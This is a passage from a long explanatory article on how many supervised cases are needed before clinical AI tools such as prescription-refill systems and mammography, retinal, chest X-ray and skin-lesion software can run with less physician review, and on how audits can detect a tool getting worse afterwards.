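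The 100-case test is too small to reliably reject unsafe tools without often failing good ones, and only adding cases can make both errors less likely at once. To be 95% confident that true agreement is above 95%, the hospital could accept only one disagreement in 100 cases, and a tool with 97% agreement would fail about four times in five. With 1,000 cases, the hospital could accept 38 disagreements, and the same tool would pass about 94% of the time.

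### Looking every month

These probabilities assume a single test. If the hospital instead scores a new batch of 100 cases every month and reduces review the first time the tool reaches 95, the tool with 90% agreement has about an even chance of passing within a year. This can happen without cheating, because a company that reports its results monthly will naturally ask to move to the next stage after its best month.

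One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and make each one stricter. With 12 looks planned, raising the pass mark from 95 to 98 keeps the 90% tool's total chance of passing within a year to less than 3%. Stricter pass marks also help when a programme judges several drug groups separately. If each of nine unsafe groups has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 37% chance that at least one will.

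Requiring a run of clean cases can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose a programme reduces review after 250 clean cases in a row and restarts the count after each error. A tool that errs once in 100 cases will reach 250 after about 1,130 cases on average, so passing depends mostly on how long the company is willing to keep trying. Fixing the fault before restarting helps, but perhaps less than expected. In 1997 Bev Littlewood and David Wright, software reliability researchers in London, showed that repeating the same test on repaired software is not always cautious enough, because the failure is a reason to trust the software less than before the first test.

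A sequential test handles repeated looks properly, by allowing for a decision after every case. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the method during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The hospital first names a disagreement rate that it would accept, say 2%, and one that it would not, say 5%, and a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test then reduces to a running score:

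- Each agreement adds 1 point.
- Each disagreement takes away 29.5 points.
- The tool passes at +95 and fails at −95.

A tool with no disagreements passes after 95 cases, and each disagreement adds about 30 cases. A tool with four disagreements in the first 25 cases fails immediately. A tool with a 2% disagreement rate gets a decision after roughly 220 cases on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 400.

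Supervisors of trainee doctors have a similar method, the learning-curve CUSUM (cumulative sum), which David Biau and colleagues described in 2008. The score again rises with each success and falls with each failure, but it never drops below zero, so a trainee who fails her first ten endoscopies still starts the eleventh at zero. When her score reaches a set level, her supervisor can treat her as competent. Even a poor performer will eventually reach that level, so the designers set it high enough that one rarely does so within a given number of procedures.

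Keeping the score from falling below zero makes sense for someone who learns from each attempt. A fixed version of a refill tool doesn't learn, so its early errors are as informative as its late ones and should stay in the score. Wald's test therefore suits the software better. The learning-curve version would suit the physicians who review the tool's work, because they get better or worse with practice.

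### What earlier evidence is worth

The counts so far have ignored anything known about the tool before its first case. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible error rate (the prior) and updates those probabilities as cases come in. It can estimate how likely the tool is to be safe given its record, which is usually what people want to know. The rule of three shows only how surprising the record would be if the tool were unsafe.

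In a simple version of the Bayesian approach, which Browne discusses in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, the limit is 3/(n + b), where b is the weight of the earlier evidence. This weight acts like a number of clean cases already in hand. With no earlier evidence, b is about 1 and hardly changes the limit. If a hospital gives a tool credit for 1,000 clean cases elsewhere, it needs 2,000 of its own instead of 3,000 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

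A company and a sceptical medical board will choose very different values for b. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can test a nuclear shutdown system or an aircraft control program for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as it must. Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the part of the prior that she can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being "90% confident" that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The method then fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as that statement allows.

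Suppose the assessor gives a probability θ that a tool is entirely free of a certain fault, and she wants 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the fault exists, it causes failures at a rate just above 1 in 1,000, because such a rate breaks the claim while being the hardest to detect. After n clean cases, her confidence is at least:

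θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

| Initial confidence that the fault is absent | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,557 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | None |

Good earlier evidence can therefore shorten the wait by three quarters, but starting from an even chance hardly shortens it compared with the rule of three. The last row is a warning, because an assessor who starts out 95% confident has already decided before seeing any new evidence.

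*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) focuses more on how long a system will keep working. With a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, 1,000 clean cases give only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean too. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the software has no fault, that chance is at least 97%, no matter how often the software would fail if it did have one. Under the same assumption, the chance that the next 100 cases will be clean is at least 99.6%.

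Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2022, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. A developer starts with a small fleet and some justified initial confidence, and each safe period supports a somewhat larger fleet. They found the approach mathematically sound under certain conditions. It is probably the best theoretical argument for introducing clinical tools in stages too, and it favours small steps. After 1,000 supervised cases, 100 unsupervised ones are much easier to justify than 10,000.

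An assessor may not be able to justify 90% confidence that a refill tool has no dangerous fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the example of a nuclear protection system simple enough that it may be perfect. A language model that interviews patients is far too complex for that. A single hard stop written in ordinary code, such as the one for lisinopril and spironolactone, could well be free of faults, and engineers can check it line by line. For the interview, the assessor could at most claim a low failure rate. If she is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 830 clean cases to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

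The same work on correlated tests also shows that a growing clean record can eventually justify less confidence in a system, if the system can't be perfect and the assessor doubts that the cases are independent. The intuition is that a very long clean run may mean either that the tool is reliable or that it keeps getting the same easy case, such as patients who renew the same statin every 90 days.

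All these methods also assume that future cases will resemble past ones, that the software stays the same and that somebody notices the failures. The initial confidence must come from evidence other than the cases being counted, or the programme counts the same evidence twice.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper limits and deliberately uninformative priors can be counterproductive when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A hospital that treats the 1.2% upper limit as the tool's actual error rate might reject a tool that is very likely better than its own clinic. But a less conservative estimate requires a prior that both sides accept, and a refill company and a medical board may not agree on one.

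### The scale of the problem on the road

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to demonstrate safety statistically. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

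Even that assumes no deaths. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish the safety of these cars by test-driving them before sale.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that developers could count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough, and seat belts and airbags would protect people in a driverless car as well as in any other. This works only if a crash is as likely to be fatal in a driverless car as in one driven by a person. Cars that avoided scrapes in car parks but failed to stop for a lorry would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate.

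Experience since then suggests counting something more common than deaths, though perhaps not as common as scrapes. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in five urban areas by June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison. Serious-injury crashes are more informative. The company reports 55 fewer than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about three instead of 58. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

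For a refill tool, the equivalent of a serious-injury crash would be a dangerous potassium level on a blood test. Such a result is far more common than a death from a disturbed heart rhythm, and the condition it shows can lead to one.

### Choosing the target

The number of cases needed depends on the hospital's target, and no formula can set that target. The hospital can require an incident rate below a fixed limit, a tool that performs no worse than its clinicians, or more benefit than harm.

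An absolute rate is the easiest to test because it needs no comparison group. But any figure is somewhat arbitrary, and one chosen without knowing how clinicians perform may be far too strict or too lenient. Suppose clinicians approve a harmful renewal in 1 of every 200 cases, and the hospital requires evidence that the tool's rate is below 0.75%, which takes 400 cases without a harmful approval. A tool with the same error rate as the clinicians would pass only about 13% of the time.

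Requiring the tool to be "no worse than clinicians" seems fairer, since patients who don't use it will see a clinician or go without care. But proving this takes many cases. If clinicians err in 0.5% of cases and the hospital will tolerate up to 0.25 percentage points more, it needs roughly 10,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of a clear answer. If clinicians err in 0.05% of cases and the tolerance is 0.025 percentage points, it needs about 100,000 in each group. This standard also counts a clinician's error and the tool's as equivalent, although a software fault can affect many more patients.

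The third target accounts for what patients lose by waiting. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars over 12 years. If regulators set the standard too high, the cars may never reach the road and produce the evidence. Kalra and Groves (2017) built a model for weighing small early risks against larger later gains in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Courthouse News quotes the argument that people should accept some mistakes from early driverless cars if human drivers make more, because the cars improve faster once in use.

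This argument is weaker for refills than for cars. Early patients bear the risk for a gain that goes mostly to later patients. More importantly, a hospital can study the tool's decisions under prospective review, so it doesn't have to remove supervision to learn. This takes physicians' time, but that is much easier to justify than an injury. Kalra's argument is stronger for questions that supervised cases can't answer, such as how patients behave once they know that no doctor is checking.

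Whether the benefits outweigh the harms can also depend on whether the hospital uses a worst case or a best guess. After 250 cases without harm, the upper limit is 12 harmful renewals per 1,000, while the best guess, using the formula from Quigley and colleagues, is 1.6. If quicker refills prevented five equally serious harms per 1,000, the hospital would stop the tool based on the upper limit but expand it based on the best guess. The best guess is a reasonable basis for a decision when harms are mild and reversible, because the hospital can change course if it is wrong. For a stroke or a fatal bleed, the hospital should use the upper limit, and it can keep reviewing cases until that limit falls.

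### Two drug groups

A hospital could turn all this into a procedure:

1. For each drug group, define the error that counts, and include errors that reviewers catch before they reach a patient.
2. Set a target rate from how bad the error is and how many patients the tool will serve in a year.
3. Measure what share of errors the reviewers find, for example with planted cases.
4. Decide how many errors to allow, and calculate the number of cases.
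5. Add the time in which the slowest important harm would appear.
6. Write down the date or case count for each look, and what happens after an error or a change to the software.
7. If the tool passes, reduce review for a small number of cases first.

The table works through steps 1 to 5 for two groups with made-up but plausible volumes.

| | Hay fever tablets and nasal sprays | Anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|
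| Renewals per month | 400 | 60 |
| Error that counts | A renewal that a physician should have stopped | A renewal that could cause a major bleed or a stroke |
| Target | Below 1 in 200 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of errors that reviewers find | 80% | 80% |
| Errors allowed | 2 | 0 |
| Cases needed | 1,575 | 3,750 |
| Time to collect them | 4 months | Over 5 years |
| Further follow-up | 1 month | 3 months |
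| Cost of full review, at 5 minutes a case | 33 hours a month | 5 hours a month |

For the hay fever drugs, the number of cases needed is 6.3/(0.005 × 0.8), or 1,575. Allowing two errors doubles the wait compared with allowing none, but it makes a good tool more likely to pass. A tool that errs in 1 of every 1,000 cases would pass about 87% of the time, against 55% if a single error failed it. The hospital would check the results once, after about five months. A tool that passed could still be making up to 24 errors a year, which is probably tolerable when most of them cause a stuffy nose or some drowsiness. The hospital would get back most of 33 hours of a physician's time each month.

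For anticoagulants, the hospital needs 3/(0.001 × 0.8) = 3,750 error-free cases, which takes more than five years at 60 a month. One error would raise the requirement to about 5,900 cases and eight years, and no company will leave its software unchanged for that long.

The hospital could shorten the wait in a few ways. If ten similar hospitals pooled their cases, they would have enough in a little over six months, provided they all ran the same version on similar records. Each hospital would still need to check that the tool reads its own records correctly. If strong earlier evidence justified 90% confidence that the tool had no dangerous fault, the hospital would need only about 930 cases, or 16 months, though it is hard to see where a new tool would get such evidence. The hospital could also count a more common error, such as renewing without a recent kidney test. To support a limit of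 1 in 100 for that error, it would need 375 cases without one, which would take about six months, but this would show only that the tool checks for kidney tests.

The hospital could instead keep reviewing every anticoagulant renewal, which takes five hours a month. When a drug has too few cases to prove the tool safe, reviewing them all takes little time.

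## Image-reading tools that work without a second reader

The main reason software replaced human readers in imaging before it replaced prescribers is probably that researchers can test imaging software on large numbers of past cases. A breast screening programme already has tens of thousands of mammograms on file and can find out which of the women later developed cancer. New software can read the same image that a radiologist read years ago, and researchers can check both readings against what happened to the patient. By contrast, a hospital that handles 60 anticoagulant renewals a month would need over five years to collect enough cases to end its review.

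Testing software on archived scans can show whether it detects cancers that radiologists missed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software found 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low because they count cancers that nobody had seen at screening and that emerged during follow-up. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a clear result. A measure of agreement with the original readings would have counted each of these flags as a mistake by the software.

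When the same team ran the software on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. File formats caused a similar problem for the kidney model in Toronto.

### Clearing only the clearly normal

The software usually gives each image a score for how likely it is to show disease. The programme chooses a threshold, reports everything below it as normal and sends everything above it to a radiologist. The software can then do harm on its own only by clearing an image that shows disease.

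Raising the threshold saves more work, but more disease is missed. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* gives figures from a study that tested three thresholds on mammograms with known results. The last two columns below apply those figures to 100,000 mammograms in which radiologists would find 600 cancers.

| Mammograms left unread | Share of those cancers missed | Cancers missed | Extra unread mammograms for each extra miss |
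|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 60% of scores | 0% | 0 | None missed |
| Lowest 70% | 0.3% | About 2 | About 5,600 |
| Lowest 80% | 2.6% | About 16 | About 720 |

At the 80% threshold, the programme misses an average of one cancer for every 5,100 mammograms it leaves unread, but the last 10,000 of those mammograms contain about 14 of the 16 missed cancers. A programme that looked only at the average could easily set the threshold too high. The 0% in the first row comes from a limited sample, so by the rule of three the risk could still be above zero.

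### Smear slides that nobody read

Laboratories started doing this in the 1990s with cervical smears, which technicians check for abnormal cells under a microscope. The company NeoPath built AutoPap, a machine that scanned the slides. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency approved it in September 1995 as a quality-control system. AutoPap could do little harm in this first role because it re-checked slides that people had already read.

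NeoPath then asked the FDA to let the machine clear slides by itself. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading. The company submitted data from about 31,500 slides, and the FDA approved the new use in May 1998. According to beudamed's copy of the approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% of all slides for a second manual review, and laboratories could not use it on slides from women they considered high-risk.

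The second review probably did little to check the machine's clearances. A slide can have a second manual review only if somebody has already read it, so these slides presumably came from the 75% or more that technicians still read. The rule would then have caught technicians' mistakes but not slides the machine had wrongly cleared.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in Greater Manchester that provided better evidence on the cleared slides. The trial tested two ways of using automation. In assisted reading, a machine picked out the suspicious parts of a slide and a technician looked at those. FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, could also mark a slide as needing no review. For 48,271 women, the laboratory read each slide both with automation and in the ordinary way, and doctors acted on the worse result. This protected the women and let the researchers learn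 about disease that only one of the two methods had picked up.

Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+, the grade of abnormality at which doctors treat a woman to prevent cancer. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the technician the abnormal cells but the technician had not recognised them. Technicians also found the work more monotonous. FocalPoint did better on its own. The 22% of slides it cleared included only 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases that the trial detected. Among 10,000 similar women, about 150 would have CIN2+, and the machine would clear about 2,200 slides, including those of about five of those 150 women.

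The trial tested both assisted reading and the "no further review" function, which removes the human reader from a fifth of the slides. Readers did worse with assistance, so Kitchener and colleagues advised against it, but they judged the "no further review" function very reliable. The NHS screening programme approved that function the same year, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011).

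A high rate of agreement on normal slides would have been weaker evidence. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, human readers confirmed over 99% of the results an AI system had called normal. But only about 5.5% of women in Manchester had a result that was not negative, so a machine that called randomly chosen slides normal there would have been right about 94% of the time.

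### An eye test with no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best when the damage is found early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It lets staff in a primary care office photograph the retina and get an answer on the spot, without a clinician interpreting the images.

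The trial behind this decision took the place of a supervised period. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company, IDx. Before the study began, the team froze the software and discussed the performance targets with the FDA. Ordinary clinic staff took the pictures after about four hours of training. To establish who had the disease, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each retina, and graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin assessed them.

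For the 819 participants with complete results, the software did as follows:

| | Reading centre: disease | Reading centre: no disease, or only mild |
|---|---|---|
| Software: disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Software: disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the tool's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), against a target of 82.5%. The sensitivity estimate beat its target, but the interval extends below 85%, so the true figure could be lower than the target.

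Abràmoff and colleagues also reported that the software's sensitivity would have been 80.7% if it had been wrong about all 40 people who had no complete grading from the reading centre. Another 33 people got no result because the software rejected their images as too poor, and ten of them had the disease. A clinic therefore has to send such patients to an eye doctor rather than treat the missing result as negative.

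The software works without a second reader and missed one case in eight. However, it detected the disease in all 16 people with the most advanced form, and guidelines call for people with mild or no disease to be tested again in a year. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and many patients would have had no examination without the software. When the software wrongly reports disease, an eye doctor sees the patient before any treatment.

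The trial also suggests that tests on archived images can overstate how well a tool will perform in the clinic. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's poorer images, which clinic staff took, its stricter reference standard and its less selective recruitment.

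By 2026 the maker reported use in over 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and it accepts liability by contract. Newer products have followed a similar route. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested the AEYE-DS system in three prospective studies of over 1,200 patients, again using a reading centre as the standard. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

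### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to write final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal. It leaves the others to radiologists. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes three steps for each new hospital. The company first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays and reports, perhaps a couple of years' worth, to see what share it could clear with high certainty. The software then drafts reports on new X-rays while hospital staff and Oxipit's own medical staff monitor them. Finally, the software reports the clearly normal ones by itself. Oxipit estimates that this covers 15% to 40% of a day's reporting.

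Setting the share separately for each hospital is sensible, because a clinic that mostly screens healthy people has a much higher proportion of normal X-rays than an intensive care unit. The supervised step should also catch problems that appear in new images but were absent from the archive.

There is little published evidence for the last step. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that ChestLink processed over 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification, and that a sensitivity of 99% "translated to zero clinically relevant errors". Those two figures are hard to reconcile. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study of ChestLink in which clinicians had called 37,048 of 82,761 X-rays (45%) normal. If the pilot hospitals had a similar mix, about 276,000 of their X-rays were abnormal, and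 software with a sensitivity of 99% would have cleared about 2,800 of them as normal. Either nearly all of these abnormalities were trivial or the supervisors caught the serious ones, in which case the record is a poor guide to what happens without supervisors.

The British study compared the software with the clinicians' original reports, so it could not detect tumours that both had missed. Following the cleared patients for a year or two would find most of those tumours. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, has since bought Oxipit, so it now has the product and the customers needed for such a follow-up.

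### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other lesions that a GP thinks might be cancer. Someone photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software suggests a diagnosis. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. According to NICE's *The technologies*, DERM can work by itself or with a "second read", in which a healthcare professional also reviews the case. The company's own dermatologists have provided the second read.

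In May 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, decided that the health service could use DERM while more evidence is collected, a period that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives as three years. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) limits its use to adults on the urgent pathway, within teledermatology services, where hospital specialists assess skin problems from photographs. The company's founder said in Daly's *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that patients with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale should still have a dermatologist's review after DERM. Presumably the data include too few cancers on dark skin to judge the software's accuracy, so keeping the human reader makes sense for these patients, as it does for anticoagulants.

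The case for dropping the second read depends partly on the shortage of dermatologists. Delays affect everyone with a skin condition, and a second read of every benign result uses up some of the time DERM is supposed to save. NICE's *Recommendations* are cautious about accuracy, stating that comparative evidence suggests DERM "may be able to" identify cancers about as accurately as dermatologists who assess photographs or see patients in person.

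A service that drops the second read needs to know how many of the lesions that DERM labels benign turn out to be cancer, and similar average accuracy alone doesn't show this. A patient whose cancer is labelled benign has no screening appointment in a year or two, and she may put off going back to her GP because of the result. The NHS could measure how often DERM misses a cancer by looking up discharged patients in cancer records. If it followed 3,000 of them for long enough and found no melanoma, it could be fairly confident that the rate of missed melanoma was below 1 in 1,000.

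In March 2026 NICE updated its plan for collecting evidence but left the recommendations unchanged, so DERM's use without a second reader is still provisional.

### One radiologist or none

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Software can replace one or both of them, and the evidence for replacing one is much stronger. The table compares each arrangement with ordinary double reading.

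| Trial and arrangement | Radiologists who read a low-scoring mammogram | Women | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI and one radiologist | 1 | 55,581 | 4% more | No comparison possible |
| MASAI | 1 | 105,934 | 29% more | 1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 |
| AITIC | 0 | 31,301 | 15% more | No comparison possible |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | 0 | 55,581 | 2% fewer | No comparison possible |

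MASAI, which ran in Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, is the only one of these trials that randomly assigned women to different kinds of reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also see what the software had found. This arrangement cut their reading by 44%.

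The trial's main measure was interval cancers over two years, which include those that the software and the radiologist both missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI therefore narrowly met this criterion. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result.

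Sensitivity gives clearer support, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would have done no harm for years.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had already found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This showed that detection had not fallen, but the researchers had to wait until two years after the last woman's mammogram to count the interval cancers. The results came out in January 2026.

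ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, compared readings of the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval from no change to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). AI alone also recalled far fewer women for further tests, 861 against 1,629 for two radiologists, according to Healthcare in Europe. These results make a reasonable case for testing AI alone, but radiologists also read all the women's mammograms in the trial, so no one depended on the software.

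### The 19,917 mammograms

The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to showing what happens when low-risk mammograms get no human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues put every woman's examination through two processes. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the software Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

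The software cleared 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations, which cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6%. The AI process found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the ordinary process. But it recalled 5.5% of women, compared with 4.8%, so it failed the trial's test for recalls.

The ordinary readers found 11 cancers among the cleared examinations, or about one in every 1,800. These make up 5.6% of the 198 cancers that radiologists found without AI. The earlier estimates from stored mammograms implied a miss rate below 0.3% for this share of unread examinations. The comparison is rough because the software and the women were different. Nine of the 11 cancers were also in tomosynthesis examinations, a three-dimensional form of mammography that fewer than half the women had. Still, a programme that relied on the earlier estimates would have missed far more cancers than it expected.

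*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 missed cancers with the 54 missed without AI. This overstates the product's advantage because it counts only the cancers in unread examinations and leaves out 13 that radiologists missed even with the software's help. In total, the AI process missed 24 of the 252 cancers that the two processes found between them, which is still far fewer than 54.

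But AITIC both gave radiologists AI support and left low-risk examinations unread. The extra cancers came from the examinations read with AI support, and leaving the others unread could only reduce the number found. A programme could keep the AI support and still have people read every examination. Double reading the 19,917 cleared examinations would take 39,834 readings and find up to 11 more cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. At a minute per reading, that is 60 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer.

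Using one radiologist would cost less but would probably find only about half of the missed cancers. ScreenPoint Medical reports that in 91% of these cases, which must be 10 of the 11, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer. Whether 60 hours is too long to spend finding one cancer depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. A programme with a long waiting list for biopsies might well save more lives if its radiologists did biopsies instead of reading these mammograms.

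AITIC cannot show what would have happened to the 11 women if the ordinary readers had not read their images, because those readers found the cancers and doctors could treat them. Some of the tumours might have grown quickly, and others might have been safe to leave until the next screening two years later. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign women with low scores to a human reading or none, then follow them for at least two years. If all 11 had become interval cancers, they would have added about 0.35 per 1,000 women, a fifth of the rate in MASAI's control group, though earlier detection of other cancers could offset some or all of that increase. A trial would need roughly as many women as MASAI to detect a change of that size.

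ScreenPoint Medical acknowledged in March 2026 that neither the FDA clearance nor the European certificate for Transpara yet covers autonomous use. Other programmes are also keeping a human reader for now. In one part of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's trial, *AIMS Norway*, one radiologist reads the examinations that software rates as low or medium risk, and two read the high-risk ones.

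### From pictures to prescriptions

The most convincing of these studies judged the software against something other than the reader it would replace. MASAI followed participants for interval cancers, and the retinal trial used better images and outside experts. They also reported misses as a share of the people who had the disease, and a refill pilot needs the same kind of figure. The retinal trial deliberately recruited extra people likely to have the disease. A refill pilot could similarly recruit extra patients who have just left hospital or started a new drug, because they would test the tool much harder than the same number of ordinary requests.

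Sample size matters too. Utah requires a sample of 250 prescriptions for each drug group. If the team in Córdoba had stopped after 250 cleared mammograms, it would have had an 87% chance of seeing no missed cancers.

Even with samples this large, the evidence for removing a reader would not transfer easily to prescribing. A mammogram contains the same information whoever reads it, so a second reader or a later version of the software can work from the same image. A refill tool gathers much of its own information. Limiting it to cases it classifies as clearly safe works only if that information reveals the danger. If the tool fails to pick up the spironolactone, the case won't go to a physician, wherever the threshold is set.

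Chatbots are also harder to retest on past cases than image-reading tools. When ScreenPoint Medical updates Transpara, researchers can run the new version on the same 31,301 examinations. A new version of a chatbot may ask questions that the old one didn't, and there is no record of how the patient would have answered them. Actors playing patients can answer some of these questions, but they know only the medical history in their script.

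A wrong clearance also has different consequences in mammography and in prescription refills. A woman whose cancer is missed has another mammogram in about two years, and a radiologist may read it. A patient whose refill is wrongly approved takes the tablets every day, and her next check may come from the same tool with the same gap in its records.

Part of a refill tool's work resembles image reading. A hospital could run the tool's decision step on 100,000 old renewals that have complete medication lists and later blood tests, then work out how many dangerous renewals the tool would have approved at each threshold, much as researchers did for mammograms. This test would not assess the interview, and it would leave out requests that clinicians refused. But it could justify reducing review early for patients with complete records and recent blood tests, while physicians kept checking the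 rest.

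## Monitoring after review is reduced, and returning to full review

Once a tool acts without a physician's prior approval, the programme must be able to detect whether the tool is getting worse and return to full physician review. Utah's pilots rely heavily on a monthly audit, which could cover as little as 5% of decisions in Doctronic's last phase. Audits this small can find common errors but are likely to miss rare ones.

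### What a 10% sample can see

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions a month and a physician audits a random 100 of them. If the tool gets a fraction p of decisions wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This chance is 63% at an error rate of 1% and 9.5% at 0.1%.

| Share audited | Chance of an error in the month's sample, if the tool errs in 1 of 100 | If it errs in 1 of 1,000 | Errors made by the time the audit finds one, on average | Physician time at 5 minutes a case |
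|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 4.9% | 20 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 63% | 9.5% | 10 | 8 hours |
| 30% | 95% | 26% | About 3 | 25 hours |
| 100% | Over 99% | 63% | 1 | 83 hours |

A 10% audit finds one error in ten, so on average nine errors reach patients before it finds the first, whatever the tool's error rate. If the tool makes one serious error a month, the audit takes about ten months to find one. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error she reads. If she misses half of them, the 63% falls to 39%.

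A programme is more likely to find errors in the same eight hours if it audits a larger share of risky cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for anticoagulants or for patients who have just left hospital, and that these account for 80% of errors. If the physician audits 60 of these and 40 of the other 900, her chance of finding at least one error in a month when the overall error rate is 0.1% rises from 9.5% to about 39%.

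The drawback is that she now sees very little of the supposedly safe group, which includes any patient whose risk is missing from the record, such as the one on lisinopril and unlisted spironolactone. The audit's raw error rate also becomes misleading. To estimate the rate for all 1,000 renewals, each error in the risky group has to count as 1.7 and each error in the other group as 22.5, so a single chance error among the 40 could make the tool look much worse than it is. A sensible programme would keep a random sample for estimating the error rate and add a weighted sample for finding faults.

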